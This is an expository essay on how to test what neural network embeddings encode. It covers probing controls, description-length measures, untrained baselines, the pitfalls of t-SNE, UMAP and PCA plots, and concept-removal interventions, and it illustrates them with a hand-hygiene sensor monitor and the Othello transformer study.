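The large probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but was far better at memorising random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

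*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. An embedding that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random tag easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this, since the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2 percent on random tags with ELMo's first layer but about 65 percent with its second. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how clearly a layer preserves word identity.

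It isn't obvious how to build a control task for sensor data, which has no vocabulary and no two identical windows. Testing the probe on people who weren't in its training data serves much of the same purpose, because memorising clips helps little with a new person. In text, however, most test words also occur in the training data.

A probe can still predict the label from position in the sequence if, for example, most recordings start with a toilet visit and end at a desk. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. One of its control tasks shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC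 is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the embeddings and their labels, and a receiver who has only the embeddings. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

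In online coding, the simpler of their two methods, the sender first transmits a small block of labels without a model, using log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

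Suppose there are 1,000 clips, each showing washing or typing. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. With one encoder, the probe gives each of the first 100 labels a probability of 0.5 and, having learned from those clips, gives every later label a probability of 0.9. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. With another encoder, the probe needs 500 clips to reach 0.9, so the total is about 576 bits. The final accuracy would be the same, but the first encoder makes the distinction much easier to learn.

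The second method, variational coding, also counts the cost of describing the probe's weights:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights, chosen in advance, β is the distribution learned from the data, and KL measures how far β diverges from α. The second term is the average code length of the labels y_i given the embeddings x_i, for weights drawn from β. A probe that has to memorise many exceptions needs precise weights, which makes the first term large.

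Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word vectors, before any recurrent layer, an ordinary probe scored higher on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3 against 93.7 percent. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs tested on these vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

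Code length still depends on the family of probes and the amount of data. A short code also doesn't show where the structure came from, since a raw spectrogram might give one too.

### Networks that never trained

Whereas control tasks change the labels, an untrained baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang included a version of this, with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy from the untrained network and 96.6 percent from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

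Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on a larger set of sentences. The online code for part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with random layers on top and 192 with ELMo's trained first layer. Training clearly helped, but random layers accounted for more than half of the reduction, presumably because they mix in information from neighbouring words.

Whether a time-series model learns a concept without labels depends heavily on the concept. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) probed Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as disk usage and response times. They tested the probe on whole series left out of its training data, and repeated the test on five different splits. They also trained four other models directly on the raw data. The table gives macro-F1, an average over classes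 that penalises both missed examples and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Concept | Toto | Best model on raw data | Toto with random weights | Toto with shuffled probe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system takes a measurement | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Part of the system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of parallel measurements | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

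Toto's embeddings beat every baseline on the first two concepts. For the part of the system, they beat the untrained copy but only matched the raw data. A random network can scramble information that was easy to read in the input, so beating one isn't enough to show that training added anything. The result in the last row may be partly due to pooling, since averaging over parallel measurements can hide how many there were.

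The models trained on raw data had only 500 series to learn from. Toto's advantage on the first two concepts therefore means that these concepts are easier to read from its embeddings than from the representations those models could learn. It does not show that the raw data lacks them.

Across many tasks, the average benefit of pretraining can be small. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models with untrained copies on up to 27 classification datasets each. They froze every network and trained four kinds of classifier on its embeddings. Pretraining raised average accuracy by 2.58 percentage points, from about 66.4 to 68.9 percent. It improved accuracy in 127 of 183 comparisons and reduced it in 53. The average benefit was similar for linear and non-linear classifiers, so it wasn't small because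 the classifiers were too simple.

The results are more encouraging for rare events, such as alarms. In *When, Not How Much* (2026), linear probes on pretrained models clearly beat a linear classifier on the raw data in 22 of 30 pairings of model and dataset. Pretrained embeddings also beat those from randomised networks on New York taxi data.

If a concept is just as readable in an untrained copy as in the trained model, it is still present in the trained model, but its readability isn't evidence that the model learned it. The trained model may also depend on the concept, since training can teach later layers to use information that was there from the beginning. Conversely, a concept can be readable without being needed for the task. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, used a probe to recover tense from encoders whose task never required it.

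### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same problem affects methods that look for concepts without choosing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations through a much wider layer, where only a few units may be active at once. Researchers hope each of these units, called latents, will correspond to one concept. Because there are too many latents to inspect by hand, researchers ask a language model to describe what activates each one, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other text.

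In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' latents predicted their activations about as well in the random copies as in the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

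Random networks could score so well because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score didn't capture this effect of training.

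In the smallest models, though, random copies scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words, so much of the structure is already in the input.

### When the concept changes with the corpus

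A probe result can also depend on which collection of examples the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, in a set of online questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but misleading idea of what the neuron represents.

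The researchers repeated this with 25 random neurons and four collections, and asked annotators whether the top ten sentences had something in common. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, compared with 14 percent of sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in the embedding space. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

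This is partly because the collections occupy different regions of the embedding space. Moving in one direction leads to the edge of a different region in each collection, and the sentences near each edge tend to be similar. People may therefore mistake a local group of similar sentences for a concept that the direction encodes everywhere.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some directions held up across four collections of text. They checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of roughly a quarter of word-neuron pairs in any one collection but only 1.9 percent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

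Testing on varied data reduces the risk of the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from at least two collections for this reason, though it notes that the problem could still arise. A trained probe can fail in the same way as a neuron's label. Mavani and colleagues applied one of Toto's probes, without retraining, to series from outside sources such as electricity and weather records. The probe, which was meant to predict how far parallel measurements would move together, did worse than always guessing the average. Toto's embeddings of those series might still contain the information, since a new probe trained on them could succeed.

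For the hygiene monitor, a direction that separates washing from typing in one office may depend on the noise of that office's tap. Testing the probe on new people at the same sink would not reveal this, so the researcher would also have to test it in buildings whose data was not used to train it.

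## What two-dimensional plots can and cannot show

To support a claim about hidden concepts, researchers often run labelled probe sequences through a model, project the embeddings to two dimensions, colour each point by its concept and look for separate patches of colour. The plot takes minutes to make and can reveal things nobody thought to probe for, such as a group of windows that all come from one faulty microphone. But its appearance depends on the projection as well as the embeddings, and the three most common projections, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, distort the data in different ways.

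### How each method draws a plot

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction along which the data vary most (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*). Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. A PCA plot shows where each embedding falls along two components, usually the first two.

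A PCA plot projects the data onto two dimensions, which can bring points closer together but never move them further apart. If there is a gap between two groups in the plot, the gap in the full space is at least as wide. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in some other direction, as with the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

Two principal components may be too few to show groups that are clearly separate in the full space. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) plot ten groups of 100 points each in ten dimensions, with the groups' centres all the same distance apart. The differences between the centres are spread equally over nine directions, so the first two components capture only about a fifth of the variance. The PCA plot fails to separate the groups, but the t-SNE plot shows all ten.

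t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, tries to keep each point's neighbours. It first converts the distances from point i into probabilities:

P_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

Here x_i is an embedding, and a nearer point j gets a higher probability. The width σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity ρ, and the program adjusts σ_i until the entropy of the probabilities around point i equals log₂ρ. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours a point has. A point that gave 30 others equal probability and the rest none would have a perplexity of exactly 30, which is a common default.

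The program then averages the two directions, P_ij = (P_{j|i} + P_{i|j}) / 2n for n points, which gives the affinities of the data. For positions y_i in the plot, it computes a second set of affinities,

Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹,

and moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the loss

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij).

Each step pulls a pair of points together if their affinity is higher in the data than in the plot, and pushes them apart if it is lower. For the first part of the run, the program usually multiplies the pull by a constant, typically 12, which draws neighbours into tight clumps. This stage is called early exaggeration.

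The loss weights each pair by P_ij, so it penalises separating two close neighbours heavily but penalises errors in the distance between two remote points only lightly. A t-SNE plot therefore gives some evidence about which points are neighbours, but the widths of the gaps and the sizes of the clusters are poor guides to the data. Adjusting σ_i also evens out differences in density, because points in sparse regions get wider neighbourhoods.

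UMAP (2018) also links each point to its near neighbours and arranges the plot to match those links. It uses a different but related loss, a form of cross-entropy. Before weighting a link, it subtracts the distance to the point's nearest neighbour, so the absolute size of the distances matters less. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) calls UMAP the state of the art for visualising and detecting clusters because it prioritises local structure. The paper also warns that careless use produces false structures and too many clusters.

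### From clusters in the data to clusters in the plot

Several theorems support t-SNE's reputation for finding clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that when the data form well-separated clusters, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast in the plot during early exaggeration. Arora, Hu and Kothari showed that the clusters also end up separated in the plot. Their result covers mixtures of round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions whose centres are at least on the order of d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. The unit of distance is the standard deviation of a cloud along one dimension.

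These proofs assume settings that people rarely use. Li and Mossel point out that the multiplier in the early stage has to grow in proportion to the number of points, but in practice it stays at about 12. Arora and colleagues' guarantee applies to the plot at the end of that stage, but most programs run for hundreds more steps. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) proves a similar result for a modified t-SNE when the number of clusters stays fixed as the data grow, which is closer to the case of a sensor recording with nine activities.

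Real data often fail the separation conditions. In 2021, Zhirong Yang, Yuwei Chen and Jukka Corander collected well-clustered datasets that t-SNE did not show as clusters even after reasonable tuning. So if washing and typing overlap in a plot, that is weak evidence that the embeddings mix them.

The theorems also describe what the plot will look like if the data have clusters. Someone reading a finished plot has to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the plot, and the mathematics gives much weaker support for that inference.

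### One plot from strong and weak clusters

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) trace the problem to the affinities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every squared distance between different points. The plot therefore doesn't change either.

In an example with four windows, two of washing and two of typing, windows of the same activity are a distance of 1 apart and windows of different activities are 2 apart. Every window then has a silhouette, a measure of cluster separation, of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

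Suppose that 2σ² = 1 for every window, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.44. The probability that t-SNE gives to a window's partner is

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 2e⁻⁴) = 1 / (1 + 2e⁻³) = 0.91.

Adding 100 to every squared distance makes them 101 and 104. This multiplies every exponential by e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the probability is still 0.91. But the unsquared distances become 10.05 and 10.20, so the silhouette falls to about 0.015.

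In this small case, one can work out the best plot exactly. Q matches P if both members of a pair lie on the same spot and the two spots are √(e³ − 1), or about 4.4 units, apart. This is the best plot for both datasets:

| Squared distances within and between pairs | Silhouette of the data | Probability given to the partner | Silhouette of the best plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |
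| 101 and 104 | 0.015 | 0.91 | 1 |

Bergam and colleagues prove a general version. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset of the same size whose average silhouette is ε times the original, and for which t-SNE can settle on exactly the same plots, whatever the perplexity. They also prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0.

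They then built such an impostor for a real dataset, a version of PBMC3k with 2,638 blood cells and 50 numbers per cell. The two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much more weakly separated in the original data. The difference was obvious in a table of the original distances. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions.

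The impostor preserves the order of the distances, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. Each window in the four-window example is also still closest to its partner. The plot shows this correctly, but it doesn't show how fragile the grouping has become. At squared distances of 101 and 104, a change of 3 percent is enough to alter a window's nearest neighbour. A cluster in a t-SNE plot is therefore better evidence about the order of distances than about their size.

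The same property can also be useful. If every window's embedding contains independent noise spread over many dimensions, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Noise with a total variance of 50 per window would add about 100, as in the example. t-SNE is largely unaffected by this, so it can show groups that the silhouette misses. Earlier researchers had proposed this use, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge it.

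Many people run PCA first and pass only the leading components to t-SNE. The cancellation is then no longer exact, because PCA changes some distances more than others. But in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds, data with very different degrees of separation still produced similar plots.

### Small changes, hidden outliers

Almost identical datasets can also produce completely different plots. For any two plots of n points that t-SNE can produce, Bergam and colleagues construct two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage. They again add a constant to the squared distances. If the constant is large enough and the result is then scaled down, any dataset comes close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Every plot that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from a nearly equidistant dataset. In an example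 with 200 points, changing the squared distances by about 1 percent led to very different plots.

The changes were chosen deliberately, and random noise would be unlikely to produce the same plots. But distances between points in high dimensions tend to be nearly equal, so the plots' sensitivity to such changes matters for embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

In another test, t-SNE clearly separated two Gaussian clouds, totalling 400 points in 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot. If the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, the squared distance between two points in the same cloud is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the mean is only a little over 2,000. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took up much of their affinity.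 Adding it hardly changed a PCA plot of the same data.

They found a similar effect in a language model's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 constructed points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, halved the topics' silhouette score, a measure of how well clusters are separated, in the t-SNE plot. In a plot of sensor windows, averages over whole recordings could cause the same problem because they also lie near the middle of the data, so it is safer to plot them separately from single windows.

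t-SNE handles outliers badly for the opposite reason. Since the probabilities around each point add up to 1, even a point very far from all the others must have neighbours, and the algorithm pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty strip between it and the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot, however extreme the outlier is. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

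In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the ordinary records, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP tended to place outliers deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did. An engineer looking for a rare event in a monitor's embeddings therefore can't rely on t-SNE or UMAP to make it stand out.

### Limits of a flat plot

Some distortion comes from having only two dimensions. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) treats the data as a graph that links each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all neighbours lie closer than r and all other pairs lie at least αr apart. The plot doesn't have to preserve distances in any other way. Even so, for an overwhelming majority of graphs on n points, the number of dimensions required grows in proportion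 to log n.

The result describes how the required number of dimensions grows with the number of points, and the bound is small for ordinary datasets. With α = 1 and 10,000 points, it is only 1.9 dimensions. But that bound holds for any space with a notion of distance. For ordinary Euclidean space, Snoeck and colleagues cite a much stronger theorem that nearly all graphs on n points require at least n/15 dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points.

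Neither figure applies directly to a hidden layer. Most of the graphs that these results count link each point to about half of the others, unlike a layer where examples of washing windows have other such examples as neighbours. If the data consisted of separate groups, with every point a neighbour of all the others in its group, a two-dimensional plot could preserve the graph perfectly. But most sparse graphs also need a number of dimensions that grows with n. Two dimensions may therefore be enough to show that groups exist, but not how the points within each group are related.

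Li and Mossel show that t-SNE can separate groups of points while losing the order within each group. They drew 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, keeping only points whose first coordinate was above 0.74 or below −0.74. The plot correctly separated the two caps of the sphere, but within each cap it mixed points with high and low values of the second coordinate. A plot might likewise separate washing from typing but scramble the order of the windows within a wash, even if the layer encoded how long the person had been washing.

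They also prove that t-SNE's loss can be lowest for a useless plot. For random points on a sphere in very many dimensions, with the same fixed σ for every point, the plot with the lowest possible loss squeezes almost all the points into a tiny region. This happens because such points are nearly equidistant, and many points can be equidistant in two dimensions only if they are in the same place. The theorem also applies to a sphere split into two caps, where Arora and colleagues' result suggests that t-SNE should succeed. Both results can hold because the caps may form separate clusters within the tiny region. Real runs may also stop at a better-looking plot with a higher loss. With the usual perplexity of 30, the program shrinks σ, which magnifies small differences in distance, so the squeezing appears only in much higher dimensions.

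t-SNE can also cut something continuous into pieces. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, derive the form that the loss approaches as the number of points grows. Its attraction term rises only logarithmically as the plot stretches the data. In the finite version, a pair of neighbours at distance t in the plot contributes log(1 + t²), weighted by affinity. At a distance of 10 this is about 4.6. The method that preceded t-SNE, called SNE, used t², which would be 100. Tearing neighbours apart is thus fairly cheap in t-SNE, which helps to open gaps between real clusters but also permits false ones.

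Calder and colleagues prove that when t-SNE plots one-dimensional data on a line, the limiting loss has one smooth best solution and infinitely many discontinuous ones that are equally good. When the data have more dimensions than the plot, as they do in practice, the limiting problem has no best solution, and they leave open how to describe what t-SNE then does. This matters for sequences because many activities change gradually, so a plot could split a single hand wash, from wetting to rinsing, into two islands without any sharp change in the embeddings.

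### Arcs and waves

Sequences cause a further problem for PCA, because neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, where each vector is the previous one plus independent noise:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t.

If the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance in component k is 6/(π²k²). The first component accounts for about 61 percent and the second for about 15 percent, even though the noise has no preferred direction. Someone who saw these figures for a hidden layer might conclude that the layer encodes one or two strong concepts.

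The shape of the plot is just as misleading. Along component k, the position at step t of n is proportional to (1/k) cos(πkt/n). Writing x for the first component and y for the second, both divided by the same constant, gives

x = cos(πt/n) and y = ½ cos(2πt/n) = x² − ½.

Plotted on its first two principal components, a random walk traces a parabola, so it appears as a smooth arc. Pairs of higher components give more complicated loops called Lissajous curves. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the predicted curves closely.

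Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any series of vectors that changes in this way, including hidden states. For example, a person in a five-minute recording might be in the restroom for the first quarter and at a desk for the last. If the hidden state drifted at random, the first quarter would lie between 1 and 0.71 on the horizontal axis and the last between −0.71 and −1. Colouring the plot by activity would show two groups with a wide gap between them, even though the state reflected only elapsed time.

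A real hidden state usually keeps only part of its previous value. The paper models this as x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where α = 0 gives a random walk and α = 1 gives independent points. By the paper's approximate formula, a state that keeps 99 percent of its previous value would still look much like a random walk over 120 windows. A state that keeps only half would spread its variance almost evenly over the leading components, and the arc would disappear.

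Smooth signals have a similar effect without any random walk. Dyer and Kording discuss a 2023 paper by Shinn, who showed that PCA produces waves from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from short signals that occur at different moments in different recordings. Handwashing is an example of the second kind, since it lasts about 20 seconds but can start at any time. The components may then oscillate even though nothing in the recordings does. Dyer and Kording note that PCA also produces wave-like components from ordinary photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

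A layer that tracked progress through a task could also produce an arc, so an arc doesn't show that the hidden state is meaningless. To distinguish such tracking from drift over time, a researcher could plot recordings in which the activities come in different orders. If position along the arc still depends on elapsed time, the plot is showing time. Drift alone is a poor explanation if washing stays in one region whether it comes early or late.

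Time also affects t-SNE and UMAP. The nearest neighbours of a window are often the windows just before and after it, so the islands in a plot may represent recordings rather than activities. Perplexity makes this worse for short events. If the plot covers a single recording, each of the eight windows in a proper wash has only seven others like it, so at a perplexity of 30, t-SNE has to spread each one's affinity over many windows that show something else.

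### Simplified views on unfamiliar data

Even an accurate plot describes only the inputs in it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a low-dimensional view of a transformer predicts its behavior on other inputs. They trained small two-layer models to predict the correct closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep.

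Plots of the second layer suggested that the model recorded how deeply each bracket was nested and used this depth to look up the most recent bracket still open. The researchers tested this kind of simplified view by building it into the model. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier positions the model draws on. In one version, the researchers reduced these vectors to their leading components, using a method much like PCA, and ran the model with the results. In another, they replaced each vector with the nearest k-means cluster centre.

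With only four components, the reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data that used different bracket types. The two often disagreed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. With eight components, the reduced model also failed on many sequences nested 11 or 12 deep, where the original often succeeded.

A simplified model could also make the original look better than it was. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences.

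Friedman and colleagues suggest that the leading components captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, while the model needed finer features for new patterns. Fitting the components to more varied data might help, but they could still omit features that explain little variance.

They repeated the test with larger models trained only on Java to predict the next character of code. Reducing the vectors changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no clear gap between ordinary Java code and Java code with deeper nesting. The largest effects came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head, one of the units that look up earlier positions, cut agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on the other languages.

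A two-dimensional plot retains even less information than the four-component model. It may separate washing and typing clearly in ordinary recordings but still omit information the monitor uses when somebody washes twice or stops halfway.

### How much to read into a plot

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these plots. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, take a confident view. They collected embeddings from 1,697 pretrained image models on eight datasets. In a t-SNE plot of one model's embeddings, flowers from two different datasets appeared in the same region, as did large mammals and vehicles from several others. They then used UMAP to project the embeddings to six dimensions and identified what they call interpretable semantic axes. One axis separated cats and their relatives from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears.

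The overlap of flowers from different datasets is fairly good evidence, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and differences between datasets would tend to separate the images. The axes are more doubtful. UMAP's loss depends only on distances between plotted points, so rotating the plot fits the data equally well. Applying PCA to UMAP's output would pick out specific axes, and Pandolfo and colleagues may have done this, since they refer to principal components of UMAP. But those components depend on how far apart UMAP placed the groups, which it controls only loosely. Probing the model's original 2,048 dimensions would better test whether it has a direction for "cat or dog".

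Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues report that the pair showed that plots of single-cell data heavily distort distances and often misrepresent both neighbours and clusters. Other researchers reply that the methods preserve cluster structure well enough for exploration.

The danger of a misleading plot is clearest when people already have strong beliefs about the groups it shows. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) discusses a study of genomes from across the United States that was criticised for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot showed well-defined clusters that were an artefact of the method, and it included no warning of this.

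The theorems support limited trust in these plots. Well-separated clusters usually show up, and neighbours in a plot are often neighbours in the data. But a plot alone is not enough evidence for claims about how strongly two concepts are separated, which concepts are closest to each other, or what an axis means.

### Checking a plot

The simplest check is to repeat the projection with different random seeds and settings. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* found that clusters and outliers changed from run to run on some datasets. On others, the plots were extremely stable even though they were overfitting noise. Clusters that appear in only some runs deserve little trust, and even those that persist could be artefacts, because every run uses the same data and loss. Varying the perplexity and leaving out some of the recordings also helps.

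A researcher can then test apparent patterns in the plot with measurements, which have to use the full embeddings rather than the plotted points. For the hygiene monitor, the researcher could count how many of each washing window's ten nearest neighbours also show washing, ignoring windows from the same recording. The silhouette would add information about the size of the gap between washing and other windows.

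To see what the same procedure finds by chance, a researcher can shuffle each dimension of the embeddings separately across windows and plot the result again. This should remove any groups that depend on several dimensions together. Any clusters that remain in the new plot need another explanation, such as the projection itself or a single dimension with a strong split.

A fairer test of the activity labels than shuffling them among windows is to slide each recording's labels along by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. Shuffling would break up every wash into scattered windows, and almost any slowly changing embedding would look impressive by comparison. Sliding keeps each wash in one piece, unless the wrap divides it, but the label no longer lines up with the sound of washing. If the real labels don't form clearly tighter groups than the shifted ones, the plot may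 show only that nearby windows are similar.

To find out whether training created the groups, the researcher also has to make the same plot and take the same measurements with an untrained copy of the network. Orhan and Lake (2023) made this comparison in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, using image models trained without labels on video from a camera worn by a young child. They computed the average embedding of each of 1,000 object classes and plotted the averages with t-SNE. Broad categories such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food tended to form groups, which were absent or much weaker in untrained networks.

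Both networks went through the same averaging, so averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. Orhan and Lake also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual images in the full embedding space. The trained model often returned images with related meanings, while the untrained one mostly returned images of similar colour.

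## Interventions that test whether the model uses the concept

Clusters and accurate probes describe the hygiene monitor's embeddings, but not what the later layers do with them. To find out whether the monitor uses the concept of washing, a researcher has to change the part of the embedding that encodes it, run the later layers, and check the alarm. In a recording where somebody flushes, washes properly and starts typing, the alarm should stay silent. If the researcher edits the embeddings of the eight washing windows to encode typing instead, a monitor that uses the difference between washing and typing should raise the alarm at the first edited window.

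### Removing a concept, or moving an embedding

Both kinds of edit can start from a linear probe. Suppose an embedding h has two numbers, with washing windows at (3, 1) and typing windows at (1, 3). A probe with weights w = (1, −1) gives each window the score w · h, which is 2 for washing and −2 for typing. The formula

h′ = h + ((t − w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

moves an embedding the shortest distance that gives it the score t. Here ‖w‖² = 2.

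To remove the concept, the researcher sets t = 0 for every window. This moves washing from (3, 1) and typing from (1, 3) to the same point, (2, 2), so nothing after this layer can distinguish them. To turn washing into typing, the researcher sets t = −2 for the washing windows only, which moves them to (1, 3).

In real embeddings, several directions may carry traces of a concept, and classifiers can often still recover it after one removal. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore uses a repeated procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe with weights W₀ and projects the embeddings onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors h for which W₀h = 0. It then trains a new probe on the projected embeddings and continues until linear probes do no better than guessing the most common class. For a concept with 45 categories, each round can remove 45 directions, so INLP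 may also destroy much unrelated information.

Later methods remove less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the average embeddings of two classes. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the smallest change that leaves linear probes with nothing to find. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with h for the embedding, it is

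r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ),

where μ is the average embedding, Σ is the covariance of the embeddings and + marks a pseudo-inverse. The formula centres the embedding and rescales it so that every direction has the same variance. P then picks out the part that varies with the concept, and the formula scales that part back and subtracts it. For a concept with two values, P covers at most one direction.

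*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduces AlterRep, a method for moving embeddings. It uses the directions that INLP finds, but pushes the embedding across each probe's boundary, whereas INLP projects it onto the boundary. A non-linear probe has no formula for this move, so researchers freeze the probe and change the embedding by gradient descent until the probe predicts the concept they want.

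Almost any change to an embedding can disrupt the output, so researchers repeat the edit with random directions. They remove the same number of directions or shift the embedding by the same distance. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's direction w, so editing along it barely changes the probe's score. If the random edit affects the output as much as the targeted one, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept.

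### Editing an Othello board

The best-known edits of this kind concern Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours on the board, which depend on all the earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the previous moves. The model received each move as one of 60 symbols with random starting vectors, so nothing in the input described the board, the discs or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this, because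 the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible openings out of the training data.

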